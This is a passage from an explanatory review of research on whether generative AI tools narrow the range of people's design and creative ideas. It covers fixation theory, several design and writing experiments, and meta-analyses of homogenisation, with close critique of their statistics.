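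This result has several possible explanations, such as students being distracted by the chat or leaving the work to others. Kohn and Smith had more control in their second experiment, where each student chatted with one partner who secretly worked for the experimenters and sent between one and twenty ideas. All of these were typical suggestions from popular categories, such as food and transport. Students who saw many of them came up with less novel ideas in fewer categories, and rarely reached the uncommon categories that the partner hadn't mentioned. The students kept working, and their total number of ideas did not change significantly, but they explored the suggested topics in more depth.

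That experiment is probably the closest of the older studies to what Ana did. She also read a short written list of typical ideas, and a model's first suggestions seem to be typical more often than not. But Kohn and Smith's students received ideas while they were working and could not ask for different ones, and the ideas appeared to come from another student. People may treat a fellow student's suggestions differently from a computer's.

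In the third experiment, some students saw typical ideas only during the first half of the session. Those who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task produced 86% more ideas in the second half and explored 57% more categories. The same break made no difference to students who had seen no suggestions, so rest alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. The memory account would predict this if the strengthened ideas fade once people stop thinking about them.

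I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

*An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, a dissertation that reports three very similar experiments, describes its findings on breaks as mixed. Smith and colleagues also gave students a 23-minute task between showing them the example creatures and asking them to draw their own, and it did not significantly reduce the copying. The studies measured different things, so a break might help people reach new categories of ideas without stopping them from copying features of an example, such as a tail.

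### Less effort and finished-looking text

A designer who already has five reasonable ideas may stop looking for more. This can happen without any effect on memory. Ana could be capable of thinking of the pulley but decide that another twenty minutes of sketching isn't worth the trouble. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the danger comes mainly from passive use, when people adopt a model's output with little engagement.

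People may also feel less ownership of ideas that a model produced, and so be less inclined to rework them or to defend an odd one against criticism. This is a reasonable guess, but none of the experiments above measured ownership. Feeling less ownership could also have the opposite effect, since someone less attached to the model's trolley might find it easier to throw away.

A model's fluent writing may also narrow later ideas. Its suggestions arrive in complete, confident sentences, while a designer's own early ideas are often rough sketches or brief notes. De Freitas and colleagues warn that people tend to overrate fluent AI text because it is easy to read, whatever the quality of the idea. They are discussing how firms screen ideas, but designers make similar judgements while sketching. A paragraph about a trolley with a folding handle and a foot brake looks thought through. A note such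 as "rope in stairwell?" looks like a bad idea beside it, though it may only be less developed.

### What each route predicts

Shared suggestions should lower collective diversity, even if each person explores widely. A narrowed search should lower individual diversity. The distinction has an exact form. Suppose $P$ people each list $m$ ideas. Let $x_{pk}$ be the embedding of person $p$'s idea number $k$, $\bar{x}_p$ the average of that person's ideas, and $\bar{x}$ the average of everybody's. Then

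$$\frac{1}{Pm}\sum_{p,k}\lVert x_{pk}-\bar{x}\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{Pm}\sum_{p,k}\lVert x_{pk}-\bar{x}_p\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\lVert \bar{x}_p-\bar{x}\rVert^2$$

The spread of the whole pool of ideas, on the left side, equals the average spread within each person's list plus the spread between different people's averages, on the right. Shared suggestions bring people's averages closer together, and a narrowed search reduces the spread within each list.

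If three people each list ideas with the embeddings A, B and C from the earlier example, the total spread is 0.356, all of it within people. If one person instead lists three near-copies of A, another three of B and another three of C, the total is still about 0.356 because the pool contains practically the same nine ideas, but almost all of the spread is between people. A researcher who measures only the pool can't tell whether each person is exploring widely or is stuck on a different idea.

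Anderson and colleagues measured the diversity of ideas both across the group and within individuals. Ideas became more similar across the group, with no detectable change within individuals. These results seem to fit shared suggestions from the model better than a narrowed search by each person. But a narrowed search can also reduce diversity across the group if everyone fixates on the same suggestion.

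An experiment could separate a narrowed search from the effect of shared suggestions by giving some designers a common list of ideas, others a different list each, and the rest no list. If individual designers in both groups with lists produced less varied ideas than those without, that would be evidence of a narrowed search. Shared suggestions would be the better explanation if variety across designers fell only in the group with the common list. The lists would need to be equally typical and equally varied, or differences between their ideas would also affect the comparison.

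Neither route requires anything unique to AI. PsyPost's *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a team's ability to innovate* describes a study in which web search helped individuals think of more uses for everyday objects. Yet groups of people working separately without the internet tended to produce more diverse and novel ideas than groups with access to it. This result would be expected if the search engine gave people the same suggestions.

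### Suggestions can also prompt new ideas

The same theory of memory also gives a reason to expect that an early answer could broaden later ideas. Suppose the model's list had included a pulley, and reading it raised the pulley's strength in Ana's memory from 1 to 4. Her chance of recalling the pulley in each search would rise from about 13% to 36%. If she had never heard of a stair-climbing wheel, a suggestion could add it to her memory, and it could remind her of other ideas.

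Nijstad and Stroebe conclude that other people's ideas help activate relevant knowledge. Nijstad and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups* (2002), that seeing ideas generally helped because people moved on to a new category more quickly. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* reaches a similar conclusion from computer simulations of associative memory, in which groups could reach ideas that individuals were less likely to generate alone. It recommends exchanging ideas in writing or by computer, alternating group work with solitary work, and choosing group members who differ.

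The disagreement with Kohn and Smith is smaller than it looks because their fake partner sent only typical ideas from popular categories, which many students would have thought of anyway. Such suggestions add little and can still crowd out other ideas. Suggestions from categories a person would not have reached should help more, and a varied group can supply them. A model's effect on later ideas therefore depends largely on whether it behaves more like the varied group or the fake partner.

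Judging by the evidence about first ideas, a model with no special instructions is closer to the fake partner, although prompts and personas can change that. But an idea that is typical for the population may still be new to Ana. No designer thinks of every common idea, so a list of obvious solutions could fill several gaps in her own. The suggestions would then widen her range of ideas while making it more like everyone else's.

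### No single mechanism explains the anchoring

Researchers have not established a single mechanism by which an early suggestion anchors later ideas. The proposed mechanisms would lead to different outcomes, and existing results don't consistently support any one of them.

If strengthened memories block alternatives, a break should help. It did in Kohn and Smith's third experiment, but a much longer break did little for the students who had seen the example creatures. If people were making less effort, they should produce fewer ideas, yet Kohn and Smith's students produced about as many as before, in fewer categories. That counts against laziness as the cause of their result, but laziness may still affect Ana, who can stop whenever she likes, while those students had to fill twenty minutes. The results of warnings don't settle whether people copy to please the experimenter, because warnings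 stopped the copying in one of the older studies but not in others.

Several of these processes may well operate together, in proportions that vary with the task. The effect of polish should be among the easier to isolate. An experimenter could show half the designers the words "rope and pulley" and the other half a full paragraph about the same device, then count how many other kinds of solution each group drew.

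## What have experiments on design tasks found?

Experiments on design tasks give some support to the claim that AI tools narrow the range of solutions, mainly the range across different people's designs. The evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because several studies asked judges how creative each design was but didn't measure how different the designs were from one another. A tool could make each design more original than its designer would have managed alone while also making the designs more alike, and these studies would detect only the gain in originality.

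### Similarity between different people's solutions

Anderson and colleagues measured both how varied each person's ideas were and how much ideas differed between people. They recruited 36 people and excluded three who hadn't followed the instructions. About a third were students, and just under a third worked in creative jobs such as writing or game design. Each person spent eight minutes on each of four prompts, two with ChatGPT 3.5 and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with suggestions such as "Turn it upside down".

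With ChatGPT, ideas lay at an average distance of 0.24 from the average of everybody's ideas, compared with 0.28 with the cards (p = 0.038). Different people's ideas were therefore closer together, though the difference only just reached significance. The distance from each person's own average was 0.65 with ChatGPT and 0.66 with the cards. (The two scores seem to be on different scales, since people's ideas ought to lie closer to their own average than to everybody's.)

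Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT didn't make anyone more fixated, but their experiment with 33 people can't rule out a small effect on individuals. The 95% confidence interval for the difference at the individual level runs from 0.04 less distance with ChatGPT to 0.01 more.

Unlike ChatGPT, the deck didn't make people's ideas more alike, though a small, fixed set of texts could easily have done so. Anderson and colleagues think this is because the cards take more interpretation. To use "Destroy the most important thing" to improve a stuffed toy, people have to decide what it might mean, and they decide differently, whereas they could use ChatGPT's suggestions almost unchanged. Participants gave themselves 48% of the responsibility for their ideas when they used ChatGPT and 64% when they used the cards, but only one of them copied everything ChatGPT had written without selecting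 or editing.

This comparison can't show that ChatGPT makes ideas more alike than they would be with no help. Eno and Schmidt designed the cards to support creative work, so the cards may have increased diversity while ChatGPT left it unchanged. Two of the four prompts also weren't design tasks, including one about what would happen if gravity suddenly became very weak. The reported scores combine all the prompts, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the two about improving a product.

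A programming experiment did include an unassisted comparison. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave 20 student programmers four Python tasks each. For two tasks, the students could use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running GPT-4.1. For the other two, they had no outside help, not even web search. In each condition, one task was algorithmic, with explicit limits on the program's running time or memory, and the other was a system design task, such as a calendar application that handles scheduling conflicts.

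The researchers discarded incorrect solutions, because wrong answers differ from right ones, and compared the embeddings of different people's solutions to the same task. For algorithmic tasks, the average distance between solutions was 45% smaller with Copilot (p = 0.005). For system design tasks, it was 15% larger, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Saghi and colleagues suggest that an algorithmic problem has relatively few reasonable approaches and that the model leads people to the standard ones. Ana's shopping brief is more like the system design tasks, where Copilot did not reliably narrow the range of solutions.

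The number of distinct ideas hardly changed with Copilot. The paper gives 18 for each condition, although its breakdown by type of task adds up to 20 without Copilot and 19 with it. For the algorithmic tasks alone, there were nine without Copilot and six with it, which was not a significant difference. But the number of distinct ideas can stay the same even when more people choose the most popular one.

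The algorithmic result depends on very few solutions. The researchers assigned tasks at random without balancing them, and their percentages imply that only one person did the third algorithmic task with Copilot and only one did the fourth without it. Measuring distance requires at least two solutions, so only the other two tasks can be compared. Together, those tasks had at most 12 unassisted and eight assisted solutions. On one of them, only two people used Copilot, so the assisted score comes from a single pair. The average distance between solutions was lower with Copilot on both tasks, falling from 0.361 to 0.231 on one and from 0.223 to 0.112 on the other.

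The form of the solutions may also have contributed to the narrowing. Seven of the 40 unassisted solutions were plain descriptions or pseudocode (an outline of a program in informal language), and none of the assisted ones were. The embeddings of an outline and a finished program might differ even if both use the same method. Saghi and colleagues chose an embedding model that is supposed to handle both forms, and the narrowing appeared every time they repeated the analysis in a different way. The result is plausible, but it needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

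Experts also rated more of the assisted solutions as fully correct (32 of 40, compared with 18 of the unassisted ones). If a problem has one good algorithm, less variety can mean that more people found it.

### Copying from an example

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues ran the closest modern equivalent of Jansson and Smith's experiments. They showed every participant an example solution and measured how much of it each one copied. The AI tool was Midjourney V4, which is an image generator, not a language model. It turns a written prompt into four pictures.

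In May 2023, the 60 participants, mostly students with some experience of visual design, had 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind, loving, caring and intelligent chatbot. The example was a friendly robot with 14 features that the researchers had chosen in advance. Twenty participants could use Midjourney, twenty could use Google Images, and twenty had no support.

Both tools increased copying. The researchers' statistical model gives its estimates on a transformed scale, which we can turn back into a number of features. Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value:

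$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{No support:}\quad & 14\,\Phi(-0.71) \approx 3.3\\
\text{Google Images:}\quad & 14\,\Phi(-0.71+0.27) \approx 4.6\\
\text{Midjourney:}\quad & 14\,\Phi(-0.71+0.32) \approx 4.9
\end{aligned}
$$

A typical sketch made with Midjourney repeated about one and a half more features than one made without support. Ordinary image search had nearly the same effect, and the uncertainty intervals for the two tools overlap almost completely. The experiment is good evidence that looking at pictures while sketching increased copying, but weak evidence that AI pictures increased it more than other pictures did.

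To measure individual diversity, two raters sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types and counted how many types each person had drawn. Participants drew an estimated average of about 3.7 types without support, 3.1 with Midjourney and 2.9 with Google Images. The estimated probability that Midjourney reduced variety was 86%. The researchers also scored originality, which reflects collective diversity because it depends on how many other participants drew the same type of sketch. It fell from about 0.86 to 0.83 with Midjourney, a difference they call negligible.

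People's prompts help to explain the copying. Of the 117 prompts, 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or a near equivalent, and 44% of Midjourney's pictures showed humanoid robots similar to the example. It seems that people saw a robot in the example, asked Midjourney for robots and then drew what it produced. Sketches with more of the example's features tended to follow pictures with more of those features (a correlation of 0.56). But this doesn't show that the pictures caused the copying, because people who were already stuck on the example would tend to request similar pictures and draw similar sketches.

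The score also doesn't detect fixation on anything other than the example. One participant typed "goddess", which had nothing to do with the robot, and then drew three similar sketches of a woman's face that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. This person's score showed little fixation. The researchers call this shift from following the example to following the tool "fixation displacement". It matters more in Ana's case than copying the example does, because her brief included no example and she saw only the model's solutions.

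### More creative, but more varied?

The favorable findings about AI in design come mostly from ratings. Fu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in the Age of AI*, asked 36 designers to make social media advertisements for a research group's new website. Almost all were under 30, and the later version of the paper, *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues), calls them novices in its full title. Each designer had 25 minutes to make one or two advertisements with ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2, and 25 minutes to do the same without AI. Half of them, chosen at random, used AI first.

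Five members of the research group rated the 105 eligible designs without knowing which ones involved AI. On a seven-point scale, the AI-supported designs scored higher than the others for creativity (3.91 versus 3.46) and weirdness (4.26 versus 3.46). The two sets of designs did not differ significantly in usefulness, visual appeal, or how well they represented the client.

These ratings don't show whether the designs became more varied, because a design that looks unusual to a reviewer may still resemble others made with the same tool. The reviewers' comments suggest that both groups of designs had clichés. One reviewer praised the "flashy colors and cute robots" in AI-supported designs, while another complained that human-only designs overused stock pictures of white human hands with white robot hands. Fu and colleagues didn't compare the designs with one another, although 105 advertisements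 for the same client would be well suited to such a comparison.

The designers also completed the alternative uses task without AI after each session, and their results showed no overall difference between sessions. However, those who had never used generative AI for design listed more uses after the AI session (14.3 compared with 12.5). This finding is tentative and needs follow-up because it came from an exploratory analysis of what appears to be only 12 people.

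*Enhancing designer creativity through human–AI co-ideation* (Wang, Khinvasara and colleagues, 2025), a study at Delft University of Technology, did rate variety. The researchers first asked 64 industrial design students what went wrong when they used ChatGPT for ideas. About half said that it repeated itself, and 22% mentioned design fixation. The researchers then built Co-Ideator, a version of ChatGPT with special instructions. It asks the designer, one question at a time, about their present experience of a product, their past experience, and then the future they would like. For instance, if a designer says that a dustbin's material is too weak, Co-Ideator asks why, and then how they might make it stronger.

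In one experiment, researchers asked 48 master's students to each produce at least four ideas for a bin, a kitchen blender or an alarm in 30 minutes. Half used Co-Ideator, which ran on GPT-4, and half worked alone. Three raters, who didn't know which ideas came from which group, gave the Co-Ideator group higher scores for novelty (p = 0.040) and quality (p < 0.001). The variety within each student's set of ideas was also slightly higher with Co-Ideator, but not significantly (p = 0.133), so the study found no sign that the tool reduced individual diversity. It did not measure whether different students' ideas became more alike.

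The novelty result is weaker than it looks. The reported ranks imply that the test treated about 203 ideas as separate cases, when they came from only 48 students. As with the 465 pairs discussed earlier, this exaggerates the certainty. If each student contributes $m$ ideas and the correlation between the scores of one student's ideas is $\rho$, the standard error should be larger by a factor of roughly

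$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 4.2 ideas per student and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.15, which raises the p-value for novelty from 0.04 to about 0.07. The quality difference would remain significant even with a correlation of 1, where the factor is 2.05 and the p-value is about 0.002.

But "quality" here meant how feasible an idea was, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects how well students understood the task. Many in the group without AI said they had trouble understanding it, and a tool that questions people about a product for several minutes probably helps with that.

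The results were more mixed in *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*. In this experiment, 32 design students in Taiwan worked on a brief for a temple-inspired product for young people. Each student spent an hour on it without AI and, on a different day, an hour with ChatGPT-4o and the image generator Midjourney v6. Three experts then scored the students' notes, sketches and prompts from 1 to 5.

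| What the experts rated | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 4.64 | 2.94 |
| Breadth and diversity of ideation strategies | 4.48 | 2.99 |
| Distinctiveness and originality of the concept | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Comparison and justification of ideas | 4.25 | 3.26 |
| Breakthrough potential and relevance to users | 3.40 | 4.66 |
| Clear and feasible plan for the solution | 3.67 | 4.22 |

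All six differences were statistically significant. A reader could use this table to argue that AI increases or reduces originality, depending on whether they look at the concept's distinctiveness or its breakthrough potential. The experts' ratings of the finished concepts' form, material, colour, pattern and style showed no reliable differences.

The breadth score was this experiment's closest measure of the range of solutions, and work done with AI scored much higher on it. However, the material the experts scored included ChatGPT's replies and Midjourney's pictures, so a student who ignored nine of the model's ten directions could still get a high score for breadth. The experts could also tell which work involved AI, because one set contained handwritten notes and the other contained generated text and images. A count of the distinct solutions each student developed would have been more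 informative.

The other Delft experiment is mostly about how people felt and worked. In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation*, Krajcer, Schut and colleagues (2026) had 35 user experience design students generate concepts with and without ChatGPT, which yielded 214 concepts, or about three per person in each condition. ChatGPT made the work faster and more convenient, but students were less mentally engaged. The researchers suggest that this may lower creative confidence and increase reliance on the tool, and they call for longer studies to check.

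That finding fits the idea that people search less when a model has already supplied reasonable answers. By itself, though, it is weak evidence about the range of solutions, because a bored student can still write down three different concepts and an absorbed one can spend the session refining just one.

### A team result that depends on the arithmetic

The experiments described so far studied people working alone. *Exploring ChatGPT's Impact on Student-Team Ideation Outcomes for New Product Development* (Bunn, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study of student teams, with 35 undergraduates, most of them in engineering-related subjects. In one class, 16 students in four teams came up with product ideas using pens and sticky notes. A week later, 19 students in another four teams did the same with ChatGPT 3.5 on a shared screen. Both classes had two eight-minute sessions.

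The class that used ChatGPT scored lower than the other class on everything the researchers counted, although they had expected ChatGPT to help. Its students averaged 5.1 ideas each, compared with 5.6 in the other class. Those ideas fell into 2.6 groups per student, compared with 2.8, and 0.4 ideas per student were original, compared with 0.8.

Dividing by the number of students is a problem here because the ChatGPT teams were larger. Adding a fifth member to a team brings more ideas, but many of them will fall into groups that the team has already covered. If we work out the number of idea groups per team instead, the result reverses:

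$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Without ChatGPT:}\quad & 2.8 \times 16 / 4 = 11.2\\
\text{With ChatGPT:}\quad & 2.6 \times 19 / 4 \approx 12.4
\end{aligned}
$$

Neither calculation is entirely fair, since a larger team should produce a wider range of ideas with or without ChatGPT. The gap in originality remains under both, but the counts are small, at roughly 13 original ideas in one class and eight in the other. Bunn and colleagues report no significance tests, and with only one class in each condition, any difference between the classes could look like an effect of ChatGPT. Each team also chose its own problem, and some problems may have more kinds of solution than others.

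The pilot is more useful as a record of how the students used ChatGPT. They typed 60 prompts and asked the model to solve their problem in only three of them. The most common type of prompt was a factual question, such as "Can zippers be waterproof?" Someone who asks that already has an idea and wants to know whether it would work.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the eight experiments by tool, comparison and what they found about the range of solutions.

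| Study | Tool | Compared with | Range of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5 | Card deck | Collective diversity lower, no detectable change in individual diversity |
| Saghi and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4.1 | No outside help | Collective diversity lower on algorithmic tasks, no reliable change on system design tasks |
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | Midjourney V4 | Google Images, or no support | Individual diversity probably lower with either tool |
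| Wang and colleagues | Co-Ideator (GPT-4) | No outside help | No significant change in individual diversity |
| *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* | ChatGPT-4o and Midjourney v6 | No AI | Only a rating of breadth, higher with AI |
| Fu and colleagues | ChatGPT with DALL-E 2 | Designers' usual tools, no AI | Similarity between designs not measured |
| Krajcer and colleagues | ChatGPT | No ChatGPT | Main findings concern speed, engagement and confidence |
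| Bunn and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5 | Pens and sticky notes | Variety within teams, higher or lower depending on the calculation |

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from treating novelty and range as the same thing. Fu and colleagues found that AI-supported advertisements were more creative, and Anderson and colleagues found that ideas produced with ChatGPT were more alike. The same set of designs could be both more creative and more alike. The two experiments that measured collective diversity directly, using embeddings, both found some narrowing. But in one, the narrowing was relative to work done with cards that may themselves increase diversity, and in the other, it appeared only on tasks with relatively few good answers.

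How people used the tool probably matters too. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, 86% of participants pasted the prompt they were given straight into ChatGPT, which makes similar answers likely. Co-Ideator starts by asking about the designer's experience, so each person's conversation contains different details before any ideas appear. That could make different people's ideas less alike. Wang and colleagues could check this by comparing ideas from different students who worked on the same product.

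How harmful AI appears also depends on what it is compared with. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found a striking difference between Midjourney and unaided sketching, but because they also tested Google Images, we know that a good deal of the effect isn't specific to AI. None of the other experiments had both an unaided group and a group with an ordinary source of ideas. Most designers look things up, so comparing AI only with unaided work may exaggerate what it changes in practice.

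The experiments are also small, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't mean much. If two separate groups have $n$ people each, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $d$ is measured in standard deviations. With 24 people in each group, as in Wang and colleagues' study, it comes to about 0.8, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. A tool could reduce variety by half a standard deviation and such a study would usually miss it. Experiments in which each person works both with and without AI can detect smaller effects, because they compare people with themselves. Pooling many experiments would give a better idea of the average size.

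The models are also old; the newest one these studies name is GPT-4.1, from 2025. Patel and colleagues found that newer models' answers are more alike, so collective narrowing could be stronger today. It could also be weaker if people have learned to ask better questions.

### No fair test of early use

None of these experiments can show that solutions narrow because people consult a model early, since they mainly compare having a tool with having no tool or a different one. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports experiments on separate stages of graphic design, which come closer to testing the effect of timing.

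Several of the experiments varied whether participants worked with or without AI first, mainly to stop practice or tiredness from distorting the comparison. Saghi and colleagues' programmers had different tasks in their second session, so those who began without Copilot didn't bring ready-made solutions to the assisted session. Fu and colleagues' designers worked for the same client in both sessions, so those who began without AI had already spent 25 minutes thinking about the advertisement when they opened ChatGPT, which is roughly what Ben did. But the researchers didn't measure how varied the designs were, so we can't tell whether the order of the sessions affected their range.

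The Taiwanese experiment comes closest to comparing early and late use. Half of its 32 students worked alone on the brief for an hour before their session with AI, and the other half used AI first. The order did not significantly affect how AI changed the experts' ratings. However, the researcher assigned the order by participant number rather than at random, and with 16 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about one standard deviation. Students who used AI first could also reuse its ideas when they later worked alone on the same brief, which would make their two sessions more alike and could hide an effect of order.

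In other experiments, participants chose when to use the model. About two-thirds of Anderson and colleagues' participants wrote down some ideas of their own before using ChatGPT, between five and six on average. Their ideas were no more varied or numerous than those of people who went straight to ChatGPT, which slightly weakens the case that order matters. But people may have gone to ChatGPT first because they were short of ideas, or written their own first because they already had plenty. Both groups also had an average similarity score of 0.99, which left little room for a difference to appear because the maximum is 1.

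Saghi and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite. The ratio of unique ideas was 0.72 when participants planned the solution themselves and used Copilot only to write it as code, compared with 0.42 when they let Copilot lead on both the idea and the code. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for future experiments, since stronger programmers may have been more willing to plan for themselves.

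Their experiment may also understate the effect of very early help. Copilot normally suggests code while a person is typing. In trial runs, it often offered a complete or nearly complete solution before participants had worked out their own, and they complained that this limited their thinking. The researchers therefore turned off automatic suggestions for the main experiment, so participants got help only if they asked for it.

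## How large is the effect across creative tasks, and when is it a loss?

De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 61 results from 19 studies, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), found that different people's creative work was on average more alike when they used AI. The shorter conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect size of d = 0.334, which researchers usually call small.

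To get d, we take the difference between the two groups' average scores and divide it by the standard deviation of the scores within a group:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}}-\bar{x}_{\text{no AI}}}{s}$$

The scores here measure how similar a piece of work is to other people's. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in both groups, the chance that a random score from the AI group is higher than a random score from the other group is

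$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.236) \approx 0.59$$

If we saw one score from each group and always guessed that the higher one involved AI, we would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

The effect size d does not directly measure how many kinds of solution disappear. It also depends on what a study scores. Suppose AI raises average similarity by 0.02. If the researchers score separate pairs of ideas, and those scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, then d is 0.2. If they first average each person's similarity to everyone else, unusual pairs partly cancel out, so the standard deviation might be only 0.04, which makes d 0.5. A pooled figure mixes studies of both kinds.

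The effect was strongest in idea generation, the category closest to design. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of finding ways to improve public transportation, which has more constraints than listing creative uses for a paperclip. The shopping brief is this kind of problem because it specifies a building, a load and a staircase. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence of differences between the other three categories (open-ended divergent thinking, writing and visual art).

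People may rely more on a model's suggestions when they need a workable answer to a specific problem. Such problems may also have fewer good answers, as Saghi and colleagues suggested about algorithmic tasks. But nobody randomly assigned the 19 studies to types of task, so the studies on idea generation may also have used different models or measures.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that publication bias, the tendency for striking results to get published more often than dull ones, explained the average. They also found a small effect in studies comparing real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Few studies made this comparison, and few tested whether people's later unassisted work stayed more alike, so the evidence on both questions is tentative.

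### A larger estimate from fewer studies

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated an effect more than twice as large. It put the effect of working with AI on the diversity of ideas at g = −0.863. Hedges' g is d with a correction for small samples, and the negative sign means that diversity fell.

| | De Rooij and Biskjaer | Holzner and colleagues |
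|---|---|---|
| Studies that measured diversity or similarity | 19 | 4 |
| Results pooled | 61 | 6 |
| Size of the narrowing, in standard deviations | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Chance that a random assisted score shows less diversity than a random unassisted one | 59% | 73% |

Much of the gap probably exists because little evidence was available when Holzner and colleagues finished their search in May 2025. Their 95% confidence interval runs from −1.328 to −0.398, so its weaker end is close to the newer estimate. One of the six results was extreme, and without it the average shrinks to −0.656.

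One of the four studies also seems unsuitable because it compared short stories by people with stories from 60 language models, rather than with stories by people working with AI. Holzner and colleagues left it out of their estimate of how much working with AI raises creativity, but included it in their estimate for diversity. People who work with a model choose and edit, so their stories should vary more than a model's own. Terwiesch and colleagues found that AI ideas were less diverse than people's in all four datasets they analysed, with differences that ranged from small to very large. Including this kind of comparison could easily inflate the estimated effect on diversity.

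Two of the six results come from one experiment, which had two AI groups and apparently compared both with the same unassisted group. If the unassisted writers happened to produce unusually varied stories, both results would be too large. De Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which allows for several results coming from the same study.

The six results behind the average also vary widely. Holzner and colleagues estimate that 93.7% of this variation is beyond what chance would produce, and that the true effect differs between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.56. If these estimates are right, 95% of such studies would have true effects between −1.95 and +0.23, from a drastic loss of diversity to a slight gain. Six results are too few to estimate that range precisely, but its width is a good reason not to apply either average to a particular design task.

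Holzner and colleagues also found that people who worked with AI produced more creative work than people who worked alone (g = 0.27). Another meta-analysis, *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, pooled 141 results from 44 studies and found a gain of 0.54, with a larger benefit for non-experts. Publication bias may have inflated that estimate. The gain in quality seems to be about as large as the loss of diversity.

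### Better stories that are more alike

Both effects appeared in a single experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Neither of the groups with GPT-4 could change the prompt or paste an idea into their story. Of the 198 people in those two groups, 175 requested at least one idea.

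Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Doshi and Hauser then used embeddings to measure how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group.

| Compared with people writing alone | Access to one idea | Access to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

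"Usefulness" covered how well the story suited its audience, whether a writer could develop it into a book, and whether a publisher would be likely to take it. Readers also found the stories from the group with five ideas better written and more enjoyable than the unassisted ones, though no funnier. But the writers rated their own stories about the same in every group.

Most of the gain went to less creative writers. Before writing, everyone took the same unrelated-words test that Wenger and Kenett gave to language models. Access to five GPT-4 ideas raised the novelty of low scorers' stories by 10.7% and their usefulness by 11.5%, which brought them level with the high scorers' stories. High scorers gained almost nothing.

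The increase in similarity was 0.87 points, about 11% of the 8.1-point range of the unassisted stories' scores. The p-value for the group with five ideas implies an effect size (d) of roughly 0.4, close to the average that de Rooij and Biskjaer found. Liu and Shu showed that the evidence weakens after accounting for the greater length of the assisted stories.

Stories by people with access to AI were also about 5% more similar to a GPT-4 idea than unassisted stories were to a randomly chosen GPT-4 idea on the same topic. This suggests writers borrowed from the model's suggestions, which would make their stories alike if the suggestions were alike. Being able to ask for five ideas didn't clearly prevent this. But people in that group requested only 2.55 ideas on average, and every request about the same topic used the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't rule out that several very different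 suggestions would help.

Doshi and Hauser compare the outcome to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves the group worse off when everybody makes it. A writer who uses GPT-4 gets better ratings and so has a reason to keep using it, but if all writers do, readers get a more uniform set of stories.

The experiment supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Each reader rated six stories drawn at random from all three groups, so no reader judged whether a large collection of assisted stories was dull. The dilemma might also limit itself. Once most stories resemble each other, an unusual one could stand out, and its writer would then gain by working without assistance, but only if readers noticed the similarity and minded it.

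We also can't assume that a design task would give the same result. Doshi and Hauser deliberately prevented any conversation with the model, whereas Ana can tell it about the narrow turn in her stairwell. As with Co-Ideator, such details might make its answers less like the ones other people get, but a longer exchange also gives the model more chances to influence her.

### Working with a person instead

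A designer who doesn't use a model might ask a colleague rather than work alone. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* reports a preregistered experiment with 68 pairs of people and 72 pairs of one person and GPT-4o. Both kinds of pair did the alternative uses task and wrote short stories, and the partners took turns responding first.

Pairs that included GPT-4o seemed more creative at first, but this was mainly because the model wrote longer answers. People's own answers were less creative when their partner was GPT-4o than when it was another person, and the human pairs' advantage grew as they went on. Working with GPT-4o did not make ideas more original or more diverse than working with a person did.

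None of this shows that people would have done better alone. Kohn and Smith found that people narrow each other's ideas too, so working with a human partner is not a neutral baseline. Finding no gain in diversity is also a weaker result than finding a loss. The result is most relevant when a colleague is available. A designer might then do better to talk to that colleague than to GPT-4o, and thirty designers who each call a different friend will hear from thirty different people.

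### Admissions essays and online writing

Outside the laboratory, researchers can study far more people, but they usually can't see who used AI. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compares college application essays by 372,793 people from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An earlier version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, says they were applying to four US universities.

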